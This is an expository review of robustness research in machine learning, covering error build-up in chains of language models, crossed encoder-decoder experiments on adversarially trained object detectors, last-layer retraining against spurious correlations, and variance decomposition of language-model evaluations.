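Access to the original question can make a chain of language models behave more like a tracker. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), each model received the original question along with all earlier answers. Over three models, the average score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, on a scale from 0 to 1, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later models may have removed some correct claims along with doubtful ones. The study used general knowledge questions, so the task may partly explain why its results differ from those of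 the financial chain.

Errors also build up when a language model edits the same document repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make an edit and then reverse it, ten times in a row. A perfect model would have returned the original document. Each edit took place in a separate session, so a model could not recover lost content from an earlier version. After 20 edits, three of the best models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

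The damage accumulated but did not accelerate. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after the first two edits. If it had lost the same share in every pair of edits, it would have scored about 56% after 20 edits, but it scored 71.5%. The content that survived the early edits may have been easier to preserve.

### When memory and shared inputs spread errors

Memory can make a language model less accurate if it contains the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even when scored only on whether each new addition was right. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Removing the earlier history helped the models that answered directly.

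Storing a stop sign detection helps the car because the detection is usually correct and the car deletes it after passing the sign. A wrong total stays in a conversation for every later turn unless someone removes it, and the model may treat it as an example of how to answer.

Using several models in parallel should make a system more robust if they make different mistakes. Yu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) with six arrangements of language models, including voting and debate, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They put a factual error into either the input of one model or the shared input of all of them. Averaged over the six arrangements, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one model received the error and by 16 to 27 points when they all did.

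Errors shared by several language models resemble detection errors that are correlated across images. A tracker can keep following a sign through a few missed images, but it cannot help if fog hides the sign throughout the approach. Similarly, votes and debates can outweigh one misinformed model, but they offer much less protection when every model starts from the same wrong fact.

How much a pipeline seems to amplify errors also depends on the metric. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports error amplification factors of 17.2 when several models worked separately and nobody checked their results, and 4.4 when a coordinating model checked them. These factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as with a single model.

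## Can exchanging components show which one makes an output robust?

Exchanging one component and measuring the output again shows how much that component matters in one system. Which decoder is better can depend on the encoder, so a crossed experiment combines every encoder with every decoder. The experimenter keeps the training data, the disturbance and the grader fixed, and measures the same output for each combination.

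### Four combinations instead of one exchange

Suppose the accuracy under disturbance, in percent, comes out like this:

| | Decoder 1 | Decoder 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Encoder B | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Average | 50 | 30 | 40 |

The main effect of a component is the difference between its averages. It is 55 − 25 = 30 points for the encoder and 50 − 30 = 20 points for the decoder. The interaction measures how much the effect of one component depends on the other:

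$$(60-50)-(40-10)=-20$$

Decoder 1 beats decoder 2 by 10 points with encoder A and by 30 points with encoder B. The two gaps would be equal if there were no interaction between encoder and decoder.

Exchanging each component only once can give the wrong ranking. If a tester starts with encoder B and decoder 1, replacing the decoder lowers the score by 30 points and replacing the encoder raises it by 20, so the decoder seems to matter more. But replacing the encoder makes the larger difference if the tester starts with any of the other three combinations.

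The effects of the exchanges aren't additive either. Going from the best combination to the worst lowers the score by 50 points. If the tester replaces the encoder first, it accounts for 20 of those points and the decoder for 30. In the opposite order, the encoder accounts for 40 and the decoder for only 10.

Chance affects the interaction more than the main effects, because the interaction adds up the random errors of all four figures without averaging them. If each figure varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a main effect also varies by 3, but the interaction varies by 6. An experimenter may need several runs of each combination to measure the interaction.

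### Backbones and detection modules

Li, Chen and Hu (2023) ran a crossed experiment on object detectors in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. A detector's encoder is called the backbone and is usually trained to classify images before it becomes part of the detector. The detection-specific modules act as the decoder.

Li and colleagues combined two backbones of similar size, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-T, with three sets of detection modules. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then refines them, FCOS predicts boxes directly, and DN-DETR uses a transformer to predict the whole set of boxes. Both backbones had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues then adversarially trained each complete detector on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object.

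The attack on each detector changed every pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

| Detection modules | Attack on labels, ResNet-50 | Attack on labels, ConvNeXt-T | Attack on labels and boxes, ResNet-50 | Attack on labels and boxes, ConvNeXt-T |
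|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 32.4 | 29.3 | 35.9 |
| FCOS | 25.2 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | 27.7 | 32.0 | 27.4 | 30.9 |

Under the attack on labels, ConvNeXt-T scored 5.9 points higher than ResNet-50 on average, while the three sets of detection modules had averages within 1.4 points of one another. ConvNeXt-T's advantage varied with the modules and was 6.9 points with Faster R-CNN but only 4.3 with DN-DETR. Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection modules.

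Their figures for the attack on labels and boxes support this less well, since the backbones differ by 5.5 points on average, and the best and worst sets of modules by 5.4. The comparison slightly favours the modules, because the gap between the best and worst of three options tends to be larger than the gap between two. Even so, the ranking of the components seems to depend on the attack.

The two backbones also differed in their pretraining. When Li and colleagues compared two versions of ConvNeXt-T with the same architecture but different adversarial pretraining, scores under the attack on labels differed by 2.2 to 3.1 points. Part of the 5.9-point gap may therefore come from pretraining. That part would still be an effect of the encoder, but an engineer could not get it just by choosing a newer architecture.

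To test their conclusion, Li and colleagues moved computation from the detection modules to the backbone. They added three blocks of layers to ConvNeXt-T and made the detection modules narrower or, in DN-DETR, shallower. Faster R-CNN shrank from 45.3 to 38.5 million parameters, the other two detectors stayed about the same size, and all three ran slightly faster. Scores rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points under the attack on labels, but also by 1.0 to 1.2 points on unaltered images. The redesign therefore improved the detectors overall but provides little evidence about robustness in particular.

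### Later studies of detectors

The backbone also mattered most in a test with natural disturbances. *COCO-O* (2023) tested detectors on sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and photographs taken in bad weather. It combined five backbones with two detector designs, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. With the same backbone, the two designs scored within 0.5 points of each other. The best backbone beat the worst by about 8.5 points in both designs, so the backbone's effect barely depended on the design.

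*COCO-O* also exchanged smaller parts of the detectors, but only with the ResNet-50 backbone. In Faster R-CNN, scores ranged from 15.1 to 16.8 with different necks (the layers that merge features of different sizes) and from 16.4 to 18.6 with different heads (the layers that produce the boxes and labels). These exchanges cannot show whether a better head would help more with another backbone.

Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, found a similar pattern in detectors that search for objects described in words. They disturbed the images with pixelation, motion blur and simulated air turbulence. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their ordinary accuracy, with 3 exceptions among 23. However, the study compared finished models that also differed in their training, which could matter a good deal. One detector, GLEE-Plus, kept 82% of its accuracy under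 pixelation after its first stage of training but only 69% after its second.

The head can still be the best place to repair a detector. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) dealt with planted triggers, patterns that an attacker has taught a detector to react to. Retraining the head alone removed the trigger's effect much better than retraining the whole detector in one of three detectors, and about as well or slightly better in the other two.

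### Inherited and gained robustness

When an encoder comes pretrained, the finished system may owe its robustness to the pretraining or to the later training for its own task, called fine-tuning. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tried to separate the two. They started from encoders with adversarial pretraining and fine-tuned them once on ordinary images and once on attacked ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary images should add no robustness of its own, so they attributed whatever remained afterwards to pretraining. If $R_{ord}$ and $R_{adv}$ are the accuracies under attack after ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning, then

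$$\text{share gained in fine-tuning}=\frac{R_{adv}-R_{ord}}{R_{adv}}$$

The table gives results for Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 steps. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| What fine-tuning changes | Accuracy under attack after adversarial fine-tuning | Share gained | Inherited accuracy under attack |
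|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 49.1% | 99% | about 0.5 points |
| The last layer and some added vectors | 53.1% | 78% | about 12 points |
| The last layer only | 54.5% | 13% | about 47 points |

Training only the last layer preserves inherited robustness because the encoder stays frozen, so a disturbed image shifts the representation exactly as far as it did before fine-tuning. The new layer's weights still affect how much that shift changes the output, as in the theoretical bounds for frozen representations. Fine-tuning the whole network on ordinary images can increase the shift, because that training does not penalise a sensitive encoder.

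The 99% figure probably overstates how much robustness adversarial fine-tuning adds when it changes the whole network. In every setting that Hua, Gu and colleagues tested, encoders with adversarial pretraining ended up more robust than encoders with ordinary pretraining after the same fine-tuning. If nearly all the robustness came from fine-tuning, the two should have ended up almost equally robust. Adversarial fine-tuning may preserve robustness from pretraining that ordinary fine-tuning destroys, and the subtraction counts the preserved robustness as a gain from fine-tuning.

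In the same tests, the effect of the fine-tuning method depended strongly on how the encoder was pretrained. Fine-tuning the whole network was the best of six methods for encoders with ordinary pretraining, but it did worse than other methods for encoders with adversarial pretraining.

Inherited robustness is useful only if the old representation suits the new task. On CIFAR-10, training only the last layer gave 37.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 59.1% for fine-tuning the whole network. It also gave lower accuracy without an attack, so the frozen representation probably suited those images poorly.

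Inherited robustness may also extend only to disturbances like those in pretraining. The encoder was pretrained with attacks of up to 4 steps per pixel. Under attacks of that size, last-layer training kept 73.5% accuracy on a set of dog photographs, compared with 42.5% for fine-tuning the whole network. Under attacks of up to 8 steps, last-layer training kept 30.9%, compared with 36.3% for a method that trains small added modules.

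Hua, Gu and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training the last layer on attacked images before adversarially fine-tuning the whole network, instead of starting the fine-tuning with a random last layer. Over five tasks, average accuracy under attack rose from 40.0% to 46.3%. About two thirds of that rise came from the dog photographs, where the combined method reached 45.57%, almost the same as last-layer training alone (45.45%). On that task, the better starting point seems to have helped mainly because fine-tuning then left the network almost unchanged.

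### Good features and a poor last layer

A last layer can also make poor use of a good representation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that rely on shortcuts in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of water birds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land, so a classifier can do well by relying mostly on the background. The disturbance is an unusual background, and the judged quantity is accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the classifier gets wrong most often.

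Kirichenko and colleagues kept the encoder and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which all combinations were equally common. They did the same for three other tasks, each with its own shortcuts.

| Task | Worst group, original layer | Worst group, new layer | Average, original layer | Average, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
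| Relation between two sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when a classifier stops using a shortcut that usually works on that data.

The encoder had learned what the birds look like even when the background was a perfect shortcut. A classifier trained without any unusual combinations of bird and background scored 38.4% on its worst group, but the same classifier scored 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They also found that no new last layer could recover the useful feature well in one artificial task. The shortcut in that task was a simple handwritten digit that always matched the label, and the useful feature was a photograph of a car or a truck.

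In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used images of skin lesions to show another limit of retraining the last layer. In the training data, coloured patches appeared next to many benign lesions and never next to malignant ones. A new last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. Some units in the representation responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, so a last layer that uses these units for the lesion also picks up the patch.

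The benefit of a new last layer depends mostly on the data used to train it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied how balanced the groups were in both the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Training the whole network on data with the same balance gave similar results. An experimenter who exchanges both the last layer and its training data therefore cannot credit the improvement to the layer alone.

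These results are compatible with the small effect of the detection modules in Li and colleagues' experiment. All their modules learned from the same images, so the experiment could not show how much a badly trained module would worsen the output. More generally, a component's measured importance depends on how different the tested versions are.

### Parts that fit only each other

Two networks that were trained separately can store the same information in different ways. Suppose encoder B produces the same two numbers as encoder A but in the opposite order. A decoder trained with A would decode them incorrectly even without a disturbance, although B is just as robust as A. A low score after a direct exchange may therefore come from such a mismatch.

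Testing the new combination on undisturbed inputs can rule out a severe mismatch, because a decoder that cannot use the representation will fail on those inputs too. An experimenter can also exchange parts between two training runs of the same design. If that also ruins the output, a low score from exchanging parts between designs is not evidence that one design is less robust than the other. The grafting tests in language models mostly avoid this mismatch because both runs use nearly the same weights.

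### What retraining can change

Training a new decoder for each encoder removes the mismatch, but it can also change the encoder unless the encoder is frozen. Li and colleagues showed how much this can matter in tests on PASCAL VOC, a smaller set of photographs. They trained Faster R-CNN detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone and attacked the labels by changing each pixel by up to 8 steps.

When the backbone learned at the same rate as the rest of the detector, adversarial pretraining raised the score only from 20.0 to 21.2. The score with adversarial pretraining was 32.2 when the backbone learned at a tenth of that rate, and 30.0 when the backbone was frozen. Someone who tried only the full rate would have concluded that the backbone's pretraining hardly mattered. But with another training algorithm, adversarial pretraining raised the score from 19.0 to 29.0 even at the full rate.

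Freezing the encoder prevents retraining from changing it, but puts encoders that need to adapt at a disadvantage. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), SwAV was the most robust pretrained encoder for person detection when the encoders could adapt, but Barlow Twins and DINO were the most robust when the encoders were frozen. The study concludes that backbone architecture matters less for detection than the overall design of the model, contrary to Li and colleagues. But the choice of encoder still made a clear difference, since attacks reduced the unfrozen detectors' performance by 72% to 89%.

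### Size and ordinary accuracy

A component may seem to matter more only because its better version is larger. In Pathak and colleagues' comparison, the correlation between a detector's size and its robustness on COCO ranged from 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the disturbance. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) evaluated 61 detectors, and the few with both good ordinary accuracy and good resistance to attacks all had large backbones.

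Li and colleagues split a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about the same number of parameters, then adversarially trained one half and froze the other. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% when they trained the half nearer the input and 9.9% when they trained the half nearer the output. The number of trained parameters therefore cannot explain the difference. However, they did not test a classifier with both halves adversarially trained, so the experiment cannot show whether the two halves interact.

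Ordinary accuracy is harder to separate from robustness. In the crossed experiment on COCO, ConvNeXt-T raised the average score by 5.9 points under the attack on labels, but also by 5.4 points on unaltered images. The attack therefore lowered the score by about 22 points with either backbone, making them almost equally robust by that measure. ConvNeXt-T was more robust when measured by the share of the ordinary score kept under attack, which rose from 54% to 60%.

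*COCO-O* corrects for ordinary accuracy with a measure called effective robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{score on unusual images}-0.45\times\text{score on ordinary images}$$

The factor of 0.45 is the slope of a straight line fitted to 11 classic detectors. If the line also holds for newer detectors, the correction rules out the possibility that a detector does better on unusual images only because it does better on images in general. After the correction, the best backbone still beat ResNet-50 by 4.7 points in Faster R-CNN and 4.9 in RetinaNet, while the best head in Faster R-CNN beat the standard one by only 1.0.

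### Attacks tuned to one combination

"The same disturbance" can mean two things when the disturbance is an attack. An experimenter can design altered images for one system and show them to all the others, or design a new attack for each system within the same limit on pixel changes.

Li and colleagues tested DN-DETR with ResNet-50 both on attacked images designed for it and on images designed for other detectors. It scored 49.1 on unaltered COCO images and 27.7 under a label attack designed for it. It scored about 34 on images designed for the other two ResNet-50 detectors, and between 35.3 and 35.9 on images designed for the ConvNeXt-T detectors. Reusing one set of attacked images would therefore have made the detector they were designed for look much less robust than the rest, and slightly lowered the scores of other detectors with the same backbone relative to those with a different one.

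A new attack for each combination rules out this bias only if it works well against every combination. One earlier defence had a reported score of 41.5 under attack. Li and colleagues kept the same limit on pixel changes but made the attack's steps smaller, and the score fell to 0.7. Running several attacks on each combination and keeping the lowest score reduces the risk that a system looks robust only because the attack was badly suited to it.

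## How much of the variation in outputs comes from each source?

Exchanging a system's parts shows how much its output depends on them. The output also varies with the question, its wording and the random draws that select each output word. Variance decomposition divides the total variation among these sources. It uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of independent sources add up, unlike their standard deviations.

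### The law of total variance

Suppose a language model answers one question many times under two prompts, and a grader gives each reply a score from 0 to 1. The scores average 0.8 under the first prompt and 0.6 under the second, and repeated runs of either prompt vary with a variance of 0.02. If half of the runs use each prompt, the overall average is 0.7. Each prompt's average is 0.1 away from it, so the variance between the prompts is 0.1², or 0.01. With *Y* for the score and *P* for the prompt, the law of total variance gives the total:

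$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_P\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid P]\big)}_{0.01}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid P)\big]}_{0.02}=0.03$$

The first term is the variance of the prompts' averages, and the second is the average variance among runs of the same prompt. Wording therefore accounts for a third of the variation and random sampling for two thirds.

A tester who ran each prompt once could not separate variation between prompts from variation between runs, because one score doesn't show how much a prompt's scores vary. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is as large as the true gap between the prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worse prompt scores higher 16% of the time. If the tester averages ten runs of each prompt, this falls to less than 0.1%.

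### Ideas for a plastic bottle

Few studies repeat their runs often enough to separate the effect of prompt wording from that of random sampling. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The researchers asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each model 100 times on each of ten prompts. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each reply.

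| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of one model with one prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

As with encoders and decoders, the interaction means that how models rank depends on the prompt. For example, Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality when it was told it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as 11th with other prompts.

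Someone who tests several prompts on a single model needs only the last three rows. If they run each prompt once, sampling accounts on average for about 18% of the variance in originality (10.6 out of 59.1) and about 69% of the variance in the number of ideas (33.7 out of 48.7). One run per prompt might be good enough to compare prompts on originality, but it would be nearly useless for comparing them on the number of ideas.

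Five of the ten prompts used a different strategy from the baseline, such as the appeal to creativity or an instruction to think step by step, so the 36.4% does not measure sensitivity to rewording. Four others only rephrased, reformatted, reordered or misspelled the baseline, and their originality scores were about the same as the baseline's. A study limited to those four and the baseline would probably have found a much smaller share. The 4.2% is low partly because no prompt asked for more ideas.

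Each reply's originality score is the mean over all its ideas, and some models listed more than 150. Averaging so many ideas removes much of the randomness, so repeated runs would probably account for a larger share of the variation if each idea had its own score.

### Splitting right and wrong answers

Romanou and colleagues applied the law of total variance to benchmark questions. They made several versions of each question, for example by adding typos, quotation marks or a persona, or by paraphrasing it. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *D* is the question, then for each model

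$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

This is a nested decomposition, because every question has its own set of versions. The first term is large if the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large if its answers switch between right and wrong across versions of the same question. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second term's share of the total. It was roughly half for most open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

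Romanou and colleagues point out that these shares are upper bounds on the effect of wording. They ran each version once, so any randomness between runs counts as brittleness. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would have a brittleness close to 100%, even though the wording had no effect on its answers. Their full derivation has a third term for variation between runs, which they assume is negligible. That is reasonable for nearly deterministic decoding, but even greedy decoding can give different replies when the batch size changes.

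The share also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, so a high share does not always mean that a model changes its answers often. In an invented example, the weaker of two models always gets 60% of questions right, always gets 20% wrong, and is right on half of the versions of the remaining 20%. The stronger model always gets 90% right and is right on half of the versions of the other 10%.

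| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 95% |
| Questions with unstable answers | 20% | 10% |
| Variance within questions | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total variance | 0.21 | 0.0475 |
| Brittleness | 24% | 53% |

The stronger model is unstable on half as many questions, but its brittleness is more than twice as high because it has few consistent failures to add to the total variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for MMLU and GPQA, where wording accounted for over half of the variance. They think many models are now about equally competent on these benchmarks, which leaves wording as the main source of variance.

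The share also rises with the strength of the disturbance. The typo setting in this study gave each word a 50% chance of an error, which is far higher than most users' error rate.

### The variance of an average

A benchmark usually reports an average score, and averaging reduces some sources of variation much more than others. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, works out the variance of the average. Leaving out the interactions, the temperature and the judges, the formula is

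$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

for *N* questions, *V* prompts and *R* runs of each combination. Suppose the variance is 0.2 between questions and 0.001 between prompts, and ignore the runs. Prompts then account for only 0.5% of the variance in single answers. But if a tester asks 200 questions with one prompt, questions and prompts each contribute 0.001 to the variance of the average, so the prompts' share is 50%. With 2,000 questions it is 91%.

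Adding questions makes a score look more precise without reducing the error from the choice of prompt. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two models. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the choice of judge model and prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time.

Messing also ran 200 MMLU questions through three models with four prompts, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving prompts made up 2.7%. He had tried a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the system cut off many replies before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. It was reasonable to exclude that prompt because it changed the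 required answer format, but the prompts' share still depended heavily on which wordings were allowed.

In a test of safety ratings with 141 items and three judge models, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, and for another 12.4% because it affected some judges more than others.

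### Seven models and one text

Finance researchers often have a language model score company documents and then treat the scores as data. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) kept the prompt fixed and changed the model. They gave seven models the question-and-answer sessions from 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers of large American companies talk to analysts. Each model scored every transcript on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, at a temperature of 0.

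On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, which is what a researcher wants to measure. The other 65.6% was related to the models. Some models gave consistently higher scores than others (33.4%), and models reacted differently to particular transcripts (32.2%). The 32.2% also includes any randomness between runs, since each model scored each transcript only once.

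Models can read a text in much the same way and still score it differently. For example, OpenAI's model gave a call by the retailer Best Buy a political risk score of 0.75 because the managers discussed import tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen cited the same discussion but gave a score of 0, apparently because it did not classify tariffs as political risk.

The transcripts' share of the variation ranged from 74% for sentiment to 4% for a measure that seemed much more objective, the number of specific terms (such as names, dates and amounts) divided by the number of words. The models gave different counts of specific terms, and their word counts were also guesses. Two models' word counts were about a tenth of the true count, and another's was more than twice the true count. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true count, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47, so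 a large part of the disagreement came from counting words, which a simple program can do perfectly.

### Why the shares cannot be compared

It is tempting to line up these percentages and conclude that prompts matter more in one task than in another. But each study varied different things and measured a different output:

| Study | Whose variance | What varied | Share from prompts | Share from repeated runs |
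|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | Originality of one reply | Models, prompts, runs | 36% | 11% |
| Haase and colleagues | Number of ideas in one reply | Models, prompts, runs | 4% | 34% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Correctness of one answer | Questions, versions of each question | About half for most open models | Included in the prompts' share |
| Messing | Average MMLU score | Questions, prompts, models, temperatures, runs | 2.7% | Under 1% |
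| Boustanifar and Mansouri | Score of one text | Texts, models | Not measured | Included in the models' share |

A source's share of the variation depends on how much the other sources contribute. A factor that the experimenter keeps fixed has a share of zero, however much it matters elsewhere. Haase and colleagues used one task, so differences between questions contribute nothing to their total. If they had added questions about 50 other objects of varying difficulty, the prompts' share would probably have fallen, even if every model had reacted to every prompt exactly as before.

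Researchers also have to decide which variation counts as error. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by language learners. The variance between the texts is 1.089. Prompts and models that rank the texts differently add 0.278, and repeated runs add 0.108. The reliability of a rating is the share of this variance that counts as signal. If a researcher only wants to know what one particular model and prompt would say again, the 0.278 belongs to the signal:

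$$\frac{1.089+0.278}{1.089+0.278+0.108}\approx0.93\qquad\qquad\frac{1.089}{1.089+0.278+0.108}\approx0.74$$

Both figures describe the same ratings, but the second applies if the researcher wants a rating that another suitable model and prompt would also give. Someone who reran one configuration five times and found an agreement of 0.93 would have no sign that the ratings vary with the model and prompt.

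Variances are more useful than shares of the total variance for comparing studies, if the studies use the same scale and a similar range of disturbances. A prompt variance of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that the prompts' averages typically lie about 0.1 from their overall mean, whatever else the experiment varied.

### Accuracy beyond what skill predicts

Differences between models are a large source of variation in several of these studies, but some of these differences may simply reflect skill, because a model that is better at a task usually also does better on disturbed versions of it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness, the correction for ordinary accuracy used to compare object detectors in the last section, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions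 and were most interested in natural disturbances, such as new photographs collected differently from the original test set.

They give the example of one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new images, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the new images, but only because it started out much better. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to 78 standard classifiers and subtracted its prediction, β:

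$$\rho=\text{accuracy on new images}-\beta(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

The line relating accuracy on the new images to ordinary accuracy is straight only after a change of scale. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains that researchers first convert each accuracy *a* into its logit, ln(*a*) − ln(1 − *a*), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose the fitted line puts the logit 0.6 lower on the new images. A classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy would then be expected to score 69% on the new images, and one with 90% would be expected to score 83%. If the first actually scores 75% and the second 76%, their effective robustness, which is actual minus expected accuracy, is about +6 and −7 percentage points.

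A straight line relating accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set to accuracy on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of that set, explained practically all the variance in the standard classifiers' accuracy on the new set. Most of the 86 classifiers that used a technique meant to improve robustness did no better than the line predicted. The main exceptions were trained on much more data, but their gains were only one or two points, and one classifier trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the line.

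*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of a training set changes a classifier's accuracy but not its effective robustness. Adding more images of the same kind moves the classifier along the line, and moving it above the line seems to take different data.

A classifier can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate under disturbance than a standard one. Taori and colleagues also tested classifiers on neighbouring video frames and scored each classifier on its worst frame. Adversarially trained classifiers beat the line by 6.7 points on average on one of the two video sets. But those with a common architecture, ResNet-50, scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than the same architecture without adversarial training. Their accuracy fell less between frames because it was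 lower to begin with. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend a technique only if it improves both effective robustness and accuracy under disturbance.

The measure also depends on the choice of baseline. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, the points do not follow a single line, because classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance while accuracy rises steeply among stronger ones. Models trained on different data are also harder to compare. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web instead of ImageNet's training set, so ImageNet's ordinary test images are already somewhat unfamiliar to it. That can lower its ordinary accuracy, and with it the predicted accuracy against which its robustness is measured. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore predicts accuracy from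 several ordinary test sets instead of one.

### Is robustness just skill?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that language models become robust on a task simply by mastering it. They tested nine open models on six sets of questions, from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each model answered 100 questions per set in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of noise in the prompt and two temperatures. A model's answer to a question counted as robust only if it was the same in all 24 configurations.

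Across all pairs of model and task, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer in all 24 configurations for 81% to 94% of reviews. On harder tasks, both figures were much lower. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from skill at the task, and that researchers may need to focus less on robustness as a separate goal.

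Part of any such correlation could be arithmetic, because accurate models have little room to vary, as with the law school admission test. If a model is 95% accurate on each of two versions of a test, its errors cover at most 10% of the items, so the two versions must agree on correctness for at least 90%. In general, for accuracy *a* on both versions,

$$\text{agreement}\ge|2a-1|$$

A model that is 60% accurate on each of two versions of a test could have the same result, right or wrong, on as few as 20% of the items. This minimum is much higher for a highly accurate model, which therefore looks consistent even if its few errors fall on completely different items each time.

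The measure in this study mostly escapes the floor because it requires agreement across 24 configurations. In the worst case, every error spoils a different item, so the share of items that are right in all configurations is at least

$$1-24(1-a)$$

This floor is positive only for accuracies above about 95.8%. At 97% accuracy it is 28%, far below the 81% to 94% on IMDB, and it is zero for all the harder tasks. The measure compares outputs instead of grades, so a model that gives a different wrong answer each time does not count as robust. A model with low accuracy could still score high by repeating the same wrong answers. The correlation is therefore a real finding about how these models behave.

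Another measure in the same paper can make an inaccurate model look robust. For questions about tables, the paper reuses results from an earlier benchmark that defines robustness as one minus the average range of a model's scores across versions of an item. A model that is wrong every time has a range of zero and therefore a perfect robustness score. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness (0.63) but solved only 4% of the items. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate model at 47%, and its robustness was 0.59. This can happen because, with two versions of each item, the lowest possible robustness is as high at 4% accuracy as at 96%.

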